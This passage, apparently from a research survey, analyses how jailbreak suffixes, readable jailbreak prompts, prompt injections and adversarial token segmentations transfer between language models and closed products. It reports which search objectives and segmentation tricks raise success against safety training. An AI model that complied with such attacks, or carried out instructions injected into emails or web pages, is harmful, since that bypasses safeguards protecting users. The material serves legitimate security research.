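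In earlier experiments, image attacks and soft prompts often transferred between near copies of a model when the extra training was unrelated to the attack. Du and colleagues trained their copies specifically to resist suffixes. Evidently, a small change in weights can stop transfer if it affects the weakness that the attack exploits.

These comparisons show that a suffix does not always work on other models with the source model's tokenizer and architecture, but changing either one could still make transfer less likely. To test that, researchers have to change one of the two while keeping the safety training the same.

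### Readable prompts and unreadable suffixes

If transfer depends on how a tokenizer splits the attack, readable prompts should transfer better than strings of unrelated fragments. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023), which introduced PAIR, tested both kinds by taking readable PAIR prompts and GCG suffixes that had worked on Vicuna and trying them on other models. The PAIR prompts transferred better to every target except GPT-3.5. PAIR prompts that had worked on GPT-4 also transferred well to Vicuna, GPT-3.5 and Gemini.

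The paper attributes this to meaning rather than tokenization, arguing that readable prompts exploit weaknesses that models share because their training data are similar. The comparison cannot separate the two explanations, because ordinary prose is both more familiar to all models and less sensitive to a change of tokenizer. Neither explanation easily fits the GPT-3.5 results, although they are consistent with the suspicion that Vicuna inherited something from ChatGPT.

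Readable prompts also transferred poorly to the strongest targets. Meade and colleagues tested AutoDAN, which evolves fluent prompts by rewriting their sentences and paragraphs. Its prompts, built on Vicuna, transferred to the six preference-optimized models about as poorly as GCG's suffixes. The prompts would have been ordinary language to all six models, so an unfamiliar split into tokens is unlikely to explain the failure.

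### Why gradient search misses prompts that transfer

Some hand-written jailbreaks work on many models, so transferable prompts exist, but gradient search seldom finds them. *Guiding not Forcing* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is because GCG's objective pushes the search towards prompts that break the model they were built on but not other models.

Yang and colleagues see a problem in GCG's requirement that the model's answer begin with an exact phrase. A model that has stopped refusing may well begin its answer in other words, and models differ in how they usually lay out a list of steps. GCG penalizes a suffix for each such difference, even if the suffix already works. The search therefore tends to select suffixes that force one particular model into wording it would not normally use. Yang and colleagues found evidence of this in Llama 3 8B. After a successful GCG search,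 the required opening was still much less probable than the openings of the model's answers to harmless requests.

They removed the two demands they considered unnecessary. The revised prompt specifies the model's opening words, so the search no longer has to force them, and the objective scores only the very start of the reply. They ran both versions on two source models and tested the results on 200 requests, three times each. The table gives the average success rates.

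| Target model | GCG from Llama 3 8B | GCG from Llama 2 7B | Revised, from Llama 3 8B | Revised, from Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 17.8% | 18.7% | 88.2% | 82.3% |
| Qwen2 7B | 31.5% | 25.3% | 87.5% | 81.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.8% | 57.3% | 72.2% | 80.2% |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 24.0% | 32.3% | 58.8% | 67.0% |
| GPT-4 | 5.8% | 6.7% | 13.5% | 16.7% |
| Gemma 7B | 0.3% | 1.0% | 10.7% | 15.8% |
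| The other Llama model | 2.2% | 2.5% | 21.0% | 5.2% |
| Average | 18.4% | 20.5% | 50.3% | 49.9% |

Requiring exact wording in the reply was the main reason attacks transferred poorly. With Llama 3 as the source model, dropping only that requirement raised the average success rate on other models from 18.4% to 44.8%. Scoring only the start of the reply, while still requiring exact wording, gave an average of 14.1%.

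Part of the improvement occurs because the revised attack also works better on its source model. Success on Llama 3 itself rose from 31.5% to 85.2%. The average success rate on the targets was about 58% of the source's rate before the change and 59% after it, so transfer improved only in proportion to success on the source. With Llama 2 as the source, the ratio rose from 40% to 64%. The Llama 2 results therefore clearly support the theory that the old objective led the search away from the overlap, but the Llama 3 results give it little support. Some of the gain on weaker targets may also come from the readable instruction in the revised prompt, which the main results do not test on its own.

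The same table also allows a test of the tokenizer explanation, and a shared tokenizer gave no visible advantage. The Vicuna model in this study is a fine-tuned Llama 2, so it shares Llama 2's tokenizer and architecture, while Llama 3's vocabulary is about four times larger. Plain GCG suffixes from Llama 2 and Llama 3 did about equally well on Vicuna, at 18.7% and 17.8%, and with the revised attack Llama 3 was a slightly better source.

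Safety training made a large difference. Vicuna and Llama 2's chat model have the same tokenizer and architecture, but the revised attack built on Llama 3 succeeded on 88.2% of requests to Vicuna and 21.0% to Llama 2. The revised attack's success rate varied by more than 70 points across the six targets that both sources attacked, but switching the source changed it by at most about 8 points on any target. We would expect this if the strength of the target's safety training largely decides the outcome. However, both sources are well-defended models from Meta, and less similar sources might differ more.

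Other researchers have changed the objective in related ways. In *Advancing Adversarial Suffix Transfer Learning on Aligned Large Language Models*, Liu, Xie and colleagues begin by optimizing only the first token of the desired reply. They report that this step is crucial for using a suffix from one model to start a search on another. *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* adds a term that favors suffixes that switch off the model's refusal mechanism. This raised success on Llama 3 from 2% to more than 56%. The same suffixes succeeded on 86% of requests to GPT-3.5, 36% to GPT-4 and 22% to GPT-4o. If refusal works similarly in different models, a suffix that disables it should transfer better than one that forces a particular phrase.

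The same paper also reports that ordinary GCG suffixes can transfer without the new term, which seems to conflict with Meade and colleagues. The best of 50 suffixes built on Llama 2 succeeded on 86% of requests to Mistral, 56% to Vicuna and 50% to GPT-3.5, whereas Meade and colleagues averaged the results of three suffixes. If one suffix in 20 transfers well, a sample of three has a 14% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 50 has a 92% chance. A small study can therefore miss good suffixes that an attacker would find by trying many. The two papers also used mostly different targets, and Mistral, Vicuna and GPT-3.5 are all relatively easy to attack.

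### Transfer to models of 2025 and 2026

Newer closed models resist transferred suffixes much better than GPT-3.5 did. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), GCG succeeded on 98% of requests to GPT-3.5, 13% to GPT-4o and 1% to Claude Sonnet 4. DSN, an attack whose objective also penalizes refusals, did no better overall, with 88%, 11% and 2%. The benefit of suppressing refusals may therefore depend on how attackers do it or how many suffixes they try.

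Success rates from different papers are hard to compare, even when the attack has the same name. Du and colleagues ran the revised attack of Yang and colleagues from the same source model, Llama 3 8B, and measured 14% success on GPT-3.5, where Yang and colleagues had measured 72%. On Yi 1.5 the two figures were much closer, at 47% and 59%. The studies used different requests and different judges, and the provider may have changed GPT-3.5 between them. On newer targets, Du and colleagues measured 20% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 11% for GPT-4.1 mini.

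Attacks often transfer better within a model family. *JailBound* (2026) reports that attacks built on Qwen 2.5 14B succeeded on 61% of requests to Qwen 3.5 9B, 36% to Gemini 2.5 Pro, 30% to GPT-4.1 and 21% to Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures are attack success rates (ASR), not ΔASR.

In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) found a sharper divide for a different kind of attack, prompt injection. The attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads during a task, such as an email or a web page. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out the instructions, which a program can check without a judge. They used GCG to build injections on Qwen3 4B, kept the cases where the injections worked on that model, and tried them on seven other models. They fitted one version of the attack to a single task and the other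 to many tasks.

| Target model | Single-task attack | Many-task attack |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |

The larger Qwen models share the source's tokenizer, but they also come from the same developer and had similar training, so the attack's better transfer within the family can't be attributed to any one of these factors. The 235-billion-parameter models differ from the source in architecture, since they are mixture-of-experts models, which pass each token through only part of the network. The attack was little or no less effective on them than on the 32-billion-parameter model, which uses the whole network for every token.

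The low figures for GPT-5 partly reflect its robustness to injections in general, rather than poor transfer alone. Hofer and colleagues also ran TAP, which uses another language model to write readable injections, directly against GPT-5. It succeeded only about 5% of the time, compared with about 45% on Qwen3 4B.

### Attacks that beat strong models

Attacks often transfer more readily from one model to another than in the reverse direction. In 2025, 464 people took part in a public competition to write prompt injections that would work on 13 current models without leaving a trace in the agent's final answer. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, had success rates of 44% to 81% on the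 other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and worked 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) similarly reports that injections that had worked on GPT-5 also worked on other models 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for those that had worked on DeepSeek-R1. According to the paper, the attacks that work on the strongest model are roughly a subset of those that work on weaker ones.

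Such a nested arrangement makes transfer lopsided. Suppose 100 prompts work on a weak model, and only 10 prompts, all among those 100, work on a strong one. All 10 attacks that work on the strong model then transfer to the weak model, but only 10% of the attacks that work on the weak model transfer to the strong one. Similarity between two models is the same in both directions, so it cannot by itself explain this tenfold difference.

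The competition data do not prove that models' weaknesses are nested. Participants could find an attack on one model and adapt it for others, which Dziemian and colleagues say may have inflated transfer. Someone who beat Claude Opus 4.5 may have started from a method that already worked on other models. Attacks also failed fairly often when replayed on the model they had originally beaten.

Automated searches do not always follow the pattern either. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) found that GCG attacks on large models usually transferred to smaller ones, but those built on Phi-3-medium hardly transferred at all. Suffixes built on Llama 2 13B, a robust model, also worked poorly everywhere. A readable attack on a strong model may need to exploit a general weakness in how models follow instructions, while a gradient search can fit one model's details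 or fail.

In *APort Vault* (2026), readable attacks hardly transferred. The benchmark tests whether attackers can get an AI agent to make a payment it should not. At its three middle difficulty levels, it ran 2,809 attacks against 14 models. Only 83 beat any model, 43 of those beat exactly one, and none beat more than five. If every attack that beat one model also beat all weaker models, those 43 attacks would all have beaten the same, weakest model.

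Chance could produce much the same result. An attack with an independent 2% chance of success on each of 14 models will beat at least one of them about 25% of the time, and in seven out of eight such cases it will beat only one. Researchers would have to run each attack several times on every model to tell a model-specific attack from a lucky one. The benchmark's last level makes the targets easier, because the agent's own instructions tell it to comply. At that level, 13 attacks beat 13 of the 14 models, though the attackers had not found a better method.

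## What happens when another tokenizer reads the attack

GCG searches over token sequences to find a suffix, but the attacker sends that suffix to the target as text. The target's tokenizer may split the text into tokens that the search never tried. If tokenizers do keep attacks from transferring, this is the most direct way they could.

### From tokens to text and back

Tokenizers can split even a string as short as "1000" differently. According to *Getting the most out of your tokenizer for pre-training and domain adaptation* (2024), GPT-2 has a single token for it, GPT-4 splits it into "100" and "0", and Llama splits it into four digits. GPT-4's tokenizer cuts numbers into groups of at most three digits before merging, and Llama's cuts them into single digits, so neither can have a token for "1000", however common the number is. The differences add up over longer texts. A short Python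 program in the same paper takes 57 tokens in Llama, 52 in GPT-2 and 40 in GPT-4.

Suppose a search on GPT-2 chose the token "1000" because its vector pushed the model towards a certain reply. Llama would instead receive four vectors, one for each digit, and every later token would move three places along. The effect would transfer only if Llama responded to the four digits much as GPT-2 responded to the one token, which is less likely in gibberish than in an ordinary sentence.

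A suffix's tokens can change even when the suffix is sent as text to the model it was optimized on. Llama 3's tokenizer splits "penguin" into p / enguin, although peng / uin would also be valid (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025, *Adversarial Tokenization*). A search that replaces one token at a time could arrive at peng / uin. But when the attacker sends the word as text, the tokenizer produces p / enguin, which the search may never have scored. Researchers call a sequence like peng / uin unreachable because no text produces it. Implementations of GCG usually convert each candidate suffix to text, tokenize it again and discard it if the tokens have changed.

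### Merges at the borders

That check can miss changes at either end of the suffix. In a conversation, the suffix sits between the user's request and the part of the chat template that opens the model's turn, and the tokenizer processes all of this as one string. The start of the suffix can merge with the end of the request, and the end of the suffix can merge with the template if the template uses ordinary characters there.

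*Are you going to finish that?* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a harmless example of such a merge, in which a prompt ends with "natural language processin" and the next piece of text is "g". Tokenizing the two pieces separately splits the last word into process / in / g, while tokenizing them together produces the single token "processing". Llama 3.2 1B gave the joined version a probability of 4.77 × 10⁻⁸ and the separate version 1.58 × 10⁻¹⁵, about 30 million times less for the same text. After "process" and "in", the model gave "g" a probability of 0.002. The full word had always been one token in its training text, so those two tokens were a sign that some other letter would follow.

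Merges like this are rare in ordinary English. Most tokenizers split text at spaces first and attach each space to the word after it, so a suffix that begins with a space cannot merge with the request. Punctuation is more likely to merge with the text around it. Xu and colleagues counted how often a punctuation mark ended in the middle of a longer token in code from six programming languages. This happened more than 50% of the time in every language for six of the seven tokenizers they tested, and between 16% and 33% of the time for Gemma's. Many adversarial suffixes are full of brackets and quotation marks, so they probably merge at their borders more often than prose does, and in ways that vary with the tokenizer.

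*AdversariaLLM* (2025) presents a toolbox for testing attacks and measures how often the usual check misses candidates that cannot be sent as text. The toolbox tokenizes the whole conversation at once and discards any candidate whose tokens would change. Over 3,000 GCG runs with 750,000 candidates, it discarded 56.4%, compared with 54.7% for an existing implementation that checks only the suffix. The difference is about 13,000 candidates, or four per run. It affected 94% of the runs, and in some cases up to 15% of the candidates that had passed the old check were unreachable. Border merges are therefore a small problem on average, but unreachable sequences in general are a large one, since they made up more than half of GCG's candidates.

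The toolbox's corrections raised GCG's success rate by up to 28% on some models. They also fixed how spaces and the end-of-turn marker were handled, so border merges may explain only part of the gain.

Researchers can underestimate transfer if they score a suffix as tokens on the source model but as text on the target. Some of the apparent failure to transfer will come from token sequences that the tokenizer never produces from text, and this would happen even if the target were an identical copy of the source. Checking the suffix against the source's template does not fully solve the problem, because the target's template puts different characters next to the suffix.

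### Why gradient search keeps to one vocabulary

GCG can attack several source models at once, but they normally need to share a tokenizer. For each position in the suffix, GCG estimates how the loss would change if each vocabulary entry were placed there, which gives a list with one number per entry. Zou and colleagues add the lists from several models to choose replacements that suit all of them. Lists from Llama 2 and Qwen can't be added this way, because Llama 2's has 32,000 numbers, Qwen's has about 152,000, and the same index refers to unrelated strings. The suffix positions don't match either, because one model's third token may cover parts of the other's third and fourth tokens.

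One way around this is to use a matrix that translates between the two vocabularies. *Spinning Language Models* (2021) does this for a different kind of attack, in which one model's output has to pass through a second model with a different tokenizer during training. If a token in one vocabulary corresponds to two tokens in the other, each of the two gets a weight of one half. For two vocabularies of 50,000 tokens, the matrix takes up about 14 gigabytes of GPU memory, and the method suits tokenizers that are already similar. A fixed matrix also ignores neighbouring characters, which can change how a tokenizer splits a piece of text, as the "processing" example shows.

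A gradient-free search avoids the problem because it can give every source model the same text, let each tokenizer split it, and combine the scores.

### Attacks built across tokenizers

Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2026), in *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors*, built suffixes in this way. Their method, RAILS, needs only the probabilities the source models assign to possible replies, so it can jointly attack models with different vocabularies. They argue that this leads the search to weaknesses that do not depend on any one tokenizer, and conclude that "cross-tokenizer optimization is the key driver of transferability".

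Their source models were Vicuna 7B, Qwen 7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, used alone and in combination. The targets were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, three closed models that are now old. For each harmful request, they tried up to 20 suffixes that had worked on the source models, and counted the attack as a success if any of them worked on the target. Every percentage they report matches a whole number of successes out of 41, so the test set evidently had 41 requests. The table adds the number of successes, in brackets, and the number of different tokenizers among the source models.

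| Source models | Tokenizers | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 1 | 51.2% (21) | 9.8% (4) | 4.9% (2) |
| Qwen | 1 | 70.7% (29) | 9.8% (4) | 22.0% (9) |
| Llama 2 | 1 | 68.3% (28) | 14.6% (6) | 31.7% (13) |
| Llama 3 | 1 | 51.2% (21) | 14.6% (6) | 22.0% (9) |
| Llama 2 + Vicuna | 1 | 70.7% (29) | 12.2% (5) | 34.1% (14) |
| Vicuna + Qwen | 2 | 78.0% (32) | 12.2% (5) | 34.1% (14) |
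| Llama 2 + Qwen | 2 | 78.0% (32) | 14.6% (6) | 46.3% (19) |
| Llama 2 + Vicuna + Qwen | 2 | 82.9% (34) | 12.2% (5) | 51.2% (21) |
| Llama 3 + Vicuna + Qwen | 3 | 61.0% (25) | 22.0% (9) | 41.5% (17) |

Allowing 20 tries per request raises these rates. The table has no row for requests sent without a suffix, so the figures are success rates rather than ΔASR.

The paper's main comparison with other attacks also makes RAILS look better than it should. It reports 82.9% for GPT-3.5, 51.2% for Gemini and 22.0% for GPT-4, and the text attributes all three to the combination of Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen. But the GPT-4 figure comes from the combination with Llama 3. With Llama 2 it was 12.2%, below the 19.5% that the paper lists for a transfer version of GCG.

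### How much of a suffix survives

Nurlanov and colleagues explain their results by comparing the tokenizers. They first measured vocabulary overlap, the share of one tokenizer's vocabulary that also appears in another's. Qwen's vocabulary contains 60% of Llama 2's tokens, but Llama 2's much smaller vocabulary contains only 11% of Qwen's. Across all ordered pairs of six tokenizers, the mean overlap was 49.0%.

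The researchers then split each finished suffix with all six tokenizers and measured what share of the tokens from one split also appeared in another. The mean was 84.0% for suffixes built on several models and 81.1% for those built on one. They read the gap as evidence that attacking several models at once leads to patterns that survive a change of tokenizer.

Both means are far above 49.0%, so vocabulary overlap is a poor predictor of how much of a suffix will survive. Llama 2's vocabulary contains only 9% of Gemini's tokens, yet when Gemini's tokenizer split suffixes built on several models, 87% of the resulting tokens also appeared in Llama 2's split. Overlap counts every vocabulary entry equally, including thousands of words from languages these suffixes hardly use, while the suffixes consist mostly of common pieces that many tokenizers have.

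Vocabulary overlap is also hard to measure. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) finds 9,651 of Llama 2's 32,000 tokens, or 30%, in Llama 3's vocabulary, while Nurlanov and colleagues report 60%. The figures from Nurlanov and colleagues also do not quite agree. They give the shared tokens as 60% of Llama 2's vocabulary, which is 19,200 tokens, and 12% of Llama 3's, which is about 15,400, but the two counts should be equal. Tokenizers differ in how they mark the space before a word, and treating that mark differently when counting may explain both discrepancies.

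The overlaps with GPT-4 are high because the developers of Llama 3 and Qwen started from OpenAI's vocabulary. Llama 3's vocabulary contains 100% of GPT-4's tokens, and Qwen's contains 99%. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) found that Llama 3's tokenizer reuses the 100,000 merges in GPT-3.5's and adds 27,744 more. Meta reports in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that the additions did not change how English is split. The *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) describes a similar extension, mainly with Chinese words and characters. However, Qwen splits numbers into single digits, so "1000" is four tokens in Qwen and two in GPT-4. Long numbers must be rare in the suffixes, since the Qwen and GPT-4 splits matched almost perfectly.

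The gap between 84.0% and 81.1% is small, about half a token in a suffix of 20. Most of it comes from a sixth tokenizer, Baichuan2's, whose model isn't in the transfer table. Without Baichuan2, the means are 88.9% for suffixes built on several models and 87.9% for those built on one. For some pairs of tokenizers, suffixes built on one model survive better. GPT-4's tokenizer preserved 86% of the tokens in Llama 2's split when the suffix came from one model and 84% when it came from several. Success on Gemini ranged from 2 requests to 21 depending on the source models, and a one-point difference in surviving tokens is unlikely to explain much of that range.

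### Why shorter suffixes transfer better

Nurlanov and colleagues also varied the length of the suffix. Suffixes of 40 to 60 tokens worked best on Llama 2, the source model, while suffixes of 5 to 20 tokens did better on GPT-3.5 and Gemini. They suggest that a longer suffix overfits either to the source model's attention patterns or to the way its tokenizer splits the text.

Re-tokenization alone would favour short suffixes. If every token had an independent 84% chance of surviving, a suffix of 5 tokens would arrive intact 42% of the time, one of 20 tokens 3% of the time, and one of 40 tokens less than once in a thousand. In practice, changes probably cluster, because a shifted boundary alters the tokens on both sides of it, so more suffixes would arrive intact. But a longer suffix also gives the search more freedom to exploit quirks in the source model's weights, which could reduce transfer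 too. Schaeffer and colleagues suspected the same of image jailbreaks, which involve no text tokenizer. One could separate the two causes by repeating the test from Llama 2 to Vicuna, which share a tokenizer. If short suffixes still transferred better, tokenization could not be the main reason.

The same arithmetic makes the successes on GPT-3.5 harder to interpret. If GPT-3.5 splits 3% of 20-token suffixes the same way the source model does, a batch of 20 has about a 46% chance of containing at least one such suffix. Some of the successes may therefore come from these suffixes. Comparing the success rates of suffixes that the target splits identically and those it splits differently would be more informative. For now, the better evidence that suffixes can still work when split differently is the transfer of single suffixes that Zou and colleagues reported.

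### Does mixing tokenizers cause the transfer?

The pairs of source models offer the fairest test of the claim. Attacks built on Llama 2 alone succeeded on 47 of the 123 combinations of request and target across the three targets. Adding Vicuna, which shares Llama 2's tokenizer, raised this by 1 to 48, while adding Qwen, which has a different tokenizer, raised it by 10 to 57. Attacks built on Vicuna and Qwen together succeeded on 51, which is 9 more than Qwen alone, the better of the two.

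This is what Nurlanov and colleagues would predict. But Vicuna is a fine-tuned Llama 2, according to LMSYS's *Vicuna Model Card*, so it also shares Llama 2's original weights and training text. Qwen differs from both in data, weights and safety training as well as vocabulary, and any of these differences could make it a useful addition. The searches on several models also ran longer, for 600 to 1,000 steps against 400 to 600 for single models, which may have helped all the combinations.

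Comparing the pairs with each other gives weaker support for the claim. Vicuna and Qwen, which use different tokenizers, did better than Llama 2 and Vicuna, which share one, only on GPT-3.5, by 32 successes to 29. The two pairs tied on GPT-4 and Gemini. Replacing Vicuna with Llama 2 in the pair with Qwen kept the same two tokenizers but added five successes on Gemini and one on GPT-4. The choice of Llama-based model therefore mattered at least as much as the number of tokenizers.

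The difference is still larger between Llama 2 and Vicuna when each is the only source. Llama 2's suffixes succeeded on 28, 6 and 13 requests across the three targets, and Vicuna's on 21, 4 and 2. Each target tokenizes both sets of suffixes by the same rules, so tokenizer differences don't obviously explain the gap. The two source models' later training is a more likely cause. Llama 2's chat model is much harder to attack, and a suffix that defeats its safety training may exploit a more general weakness. Meade and colleagues saw no such advantage for well-defended sources, but they used only three suffixes per source.

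Nurlanov and colleagues cite the rise on GPT-4 from 12.2% to 22.0% as their main evidence for mixing tokenizers. They describe the change as adding a model with a different tokenizer, but the table shows that Llama 3 replaced Llama 2. This increased the number of tokenizers from two to three, but it also introduced a model with different training data and safety training. Meta attributes Llama 3's better performance mainly to better data and more training.

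The rise is four requests, from 5 successes to 9. This would be weak evidence even in the most favourable case, where the two combinations gave different results on only four requests and Llama 3's succeeded on all of them. By chance alone, all four would favour the same combination one time in eight. Successes also fell from 34 to 25 on GPT-3.5 and from 21 to 17 on Gemini. The fall on GPT-3.5 is especially hard to reconcile with the claim, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 have the same tokenizer and so, apart from possible border merges, receive a suffix as the same tokens. If the third tokenizer had made the suffixes more robust to re-tokenization, both models should have become easier to attack.

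If the tokenizer explanation is right, sources whose tokens survive intact should also do best. GPT-4's tokenizer leaves the tokens in Qwen's suffixes almost unchanged but alters about 14% of those in Llama 2's. Yet Qwen's suffixes succeeded on four requests to GPT-4 and Llama 2's on six. A difference of two requests doesn't show that Qwen is the worse source, but its near-perfect token match had no visible benefit. The GPT-3.5 results don't support the prediction either. Llama 3's tokens also survive there, but its suffixes succeeded on 21 requests, the same as Vicuna's and seven fewer than Llama 2's.

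Gemini is the only target where the prediction seems to hold. Its tokenizer preserves 88% of the tokens in Llama 2's split and 80% of those in Qwen's, and attacks from Llama 2 had 13 successes compared with 9 for Qwen. But attacks from Vicuna, which has the same tokenizer as Llama 2, had only 2 successes.

### Separating the tokenizer from the rest of the model

All these comparisons use finished models that differ in many ways. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025), in *TokSuite*, warn against judging the tokenizers of Qwen 3 and Llama 3 by comparing the two models, since their data, training time and architecture also differ. They trained 14 models of about a billion parameters with the same architecture and mix of training data, each with a different tokenizer. The tokenizers' vocabularies range from 259 entries to more than 256,000. Models whose vocabularies shared a token started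 training with the same embedding vector for it.

Even these models differ in more than their tokenizers. Each was trained on about 100 billion tokens, but some tokenizers fit more text into each token. The model with the smallest vocabulary saw about 100 gigabytes of text, and the one with Gemma 2's tokenizer saw 471. Altıntaş and colleagues also trained four models on equal amounts of text to check whether this mattered. They tested all 14 models on ordinary variations such as misspellings and look-alike characters, not on jailbreaks, and the models have had no safety training. To test transfer, researchers could give them all the same safety training, build suffixes on each one and try those suffixes on the other 13.

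Interpreting the results also requires knowing how well attacks transfer between models that share a tokenizer. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) shows why this matters. The researchers started with 75 one-billion-parameter models, three pretrained on each of 25 datasets with different random seeds. They gave each model the same safety training in two separate runs, producing 150 models. Each of these answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. The researchers then calculated the share of replies to each prompt that were not refusals and correlated these shares between models.

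Two copies of one pretrained model, safety-trained on the same data in different orders, had a correlation of 0.984. Models from separate pretraining runs on the same data had a correlation of 0.811, although they shared a tokenizer, an architecture and a safety training method. Using different pretraining data lowered it only slightly more, to 0.779. The same prompt template worked best on both models in 67% of pairs from the same pretraining run, but in 27% of pairs from separate runs. A shared tokenizer is therefore not enough to make two models vulnerable to the same prompts, which is consistent with suffixes failing to transfer between the two Llama 2 chat models. The prompts came from public collections and were not built against any of these models, so the correlations are not transfer rates, and results might differ for suffixes built by search.

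Starting two models from the same weights does not remove this variation. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice with its original seed, which fixes both the starting weights and the order of the data. The new models were barely more similar to the original, or to each other, than models trained with different seeds. So even though TokSuite's models share a starting point, two of them may differ for reasons other than their tokenizers. To isolate the tokenizer's effect, researchers would have to train several models with each tokenizer and check whether attacks transfer less between models with different tokenizers than between models with the same one.

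## What changes when only the segmentation of a text changes

Models with different tokenizers usually differ in their weights and training data too. A cleaner test keeps the model and text the same and changes only the tokens, so any change in behaviour beyond chance must come from the tokens. For example, Llama 3's tokenizer always splits "penguin" into p / enguin, but anyone who runs the model on their own computer can bypass the tokenizer and enter peng / uin instead. Researchers call any segmentation other than the tokenizer's usual one a non-canonical tokenization.

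A word of n letters can be cut in n − 1 places, so it has at most 2^(n−1) segmentations, or 64 for "penguin". The real number is smaller because every piece has to be in the vocabulary. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a vocabulary with all single letters plus "re", "ol", "ution" and "revolution". This vocabulary allows nine segmentations of "revolution": the whole word, and eight that come from keeping or splitting each of the three shorter pieces. Ten such words in a row would have 9^10 segmentations, or about 3.5 billion, and developers normally train a model on only one of them.

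### How much of the meaning survives

Chat models handle text surprisingly well when it is split into tokens differently from how their tokenizer would normally split it. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) took the questions from 20 benchmarks and randomly broke their tokens into smaller ones. On average, Qwen 2.5 7B kept 93.4% of its normal score, Llama 3.1 8B kept 87.7% and OLMo 2 7B kept 73.1%. When every character was a separate token, they kept 90.8%, 79.4% and 62.0%, respectively.

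A model sometimes performs better with a segmentation other than its usual one. Llama 3.1 groups digits in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes 100 / 000 / 0. When Zheng and colleagues grouped the digits from the right instead, as 1 / 000 / 000, the model's accuracy at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2%.

Those benchmarks were mostly in English, and the losses are larger in other languages. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, ran a similar test in 27 languages. With random segmentation, Llama 3.1 8B lost 23.8% of its normal score, while Qwen3 8B lost 11.4% and Gemma 3 12B lost 9.9%. Scores fell more in languages where the tokenizer already cuts each word into many pieces.

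Tests with random segmentations also understate how much damage an attacker could do by choosing one. Steger and colleagues fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on puzzles about the letters in words, and it reached 94% accuracy. Random segmentation lowered that by about 30 percentage points. When they instead searched for the segmentation most likely to cause errors, accuracy fell to 6.1%.

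### Refusals that depend on the tokens

Geh and colleagues tested whether a model that can still interpret an unusually segmented request will refuse it. They first took one harmful request and drew random segmentations at increasing distances from the usual one. They gave these versions of the request to small Llama 3, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 models, and a judge scored how fully the replies complied. Compliance tended to be lowest for the usual segmentation. Llama 3's compliance rose at first as the segmentations moved further from the usual one, then fell, perhaps because the model became less able to interpret the request.

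They then searched for segmentations that made an agreeing reply more likely, without changing a letter of the request. They drew 32 replies to each request and counted a reply as a success only if a judge gave it the highest of five harmfulness scores. The table shows the success rate with the usual tokens, then with the chosen ones.

| Model | AdvBench (520 requests) | Malicious (100 requests) | Masterkey (45 requests) |
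|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 1.1% → 23.7% | 5.1% → 39.4% | 9.7% → 27.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 0.6% → 6.1% | 0.1% → 1.4% | 7.4% → 11.5% |
| OLMo 2 | 0.3% → 10.8% | 0.9% → 9.0% | 8.5% → 13.4% |

The rate rose in all nine cases, so safety behaviour can depend on the tokens alone. The effect varies greatly between models. On all three sets of requests, the chosen segmentations beat GCG on Llama 3 but did worse than GCG on Gemma 2. GCG had only 100 search steps in this comparison, a fifth of what Chao and colleagues allowed it. The table also has no results for random segmentations, so it is hard to tell how much the search for segmentations added.

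Geh and colleagues attribute the result to how much training each ability receives. A model learns what words mean from an enormous body of text, and this knowledge carries over to segmentations that the text never contained. It learns to refuse from a much smaller set of examples, all segmented in the usual way, so refusal carries over less well. They conclude that developers may have to build safety into the first stage of training.

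Experiments by Zheng and colleagues support the first half of this explanation. Llama 3.1 8B could repeat oddly segmented words about 91% of the time before chat training and 92% afterwards. But neither version could reliably tell an odd segmentation from a real misspelling, scoring 48% and 56% on a test where guessing would give 50%.

The small amount of chat training cannot fully explain why refusal carries over less well to unfamiliar segmentations, because some habits from that training do carry over. Before chat training, models given oddly segmented text answered in garbled words, as if continuing a badly spelled document. Fine-tuning on example dialogues taught them to answer fluently however the request was segmented. Refusal may carry over less well because only some of the dialogues teach it, while all of them teach fluent writing.

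### Why a text box blocks the attack

An attack that needs a segmentation the tokenizer never produces, such as peng / uin, works only if the attacker can enter token IDs directly. A chat window accepts only characters, which the provider's tokenizer then segments in its usual way, so the attack fails even if the closed model is an exact copy of the open one. Segmentation attacks therefore cannot explain any of the successful transfers to closed models, where researchers sent ordinary text. The segmentation of a transferred suffix can also change, but in that case the target's own tokenizer makes the change.

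A provider that accepts token numbers can remove the attacker's segmentation by converting the numbers to text and tokenizing the text again. Geh and colleagues note that this can lose information, because some vocabularies contain several tokens for the same string. Gemma 2, for example, has two for the letter "q". People who run an open model themselves can skip this step.

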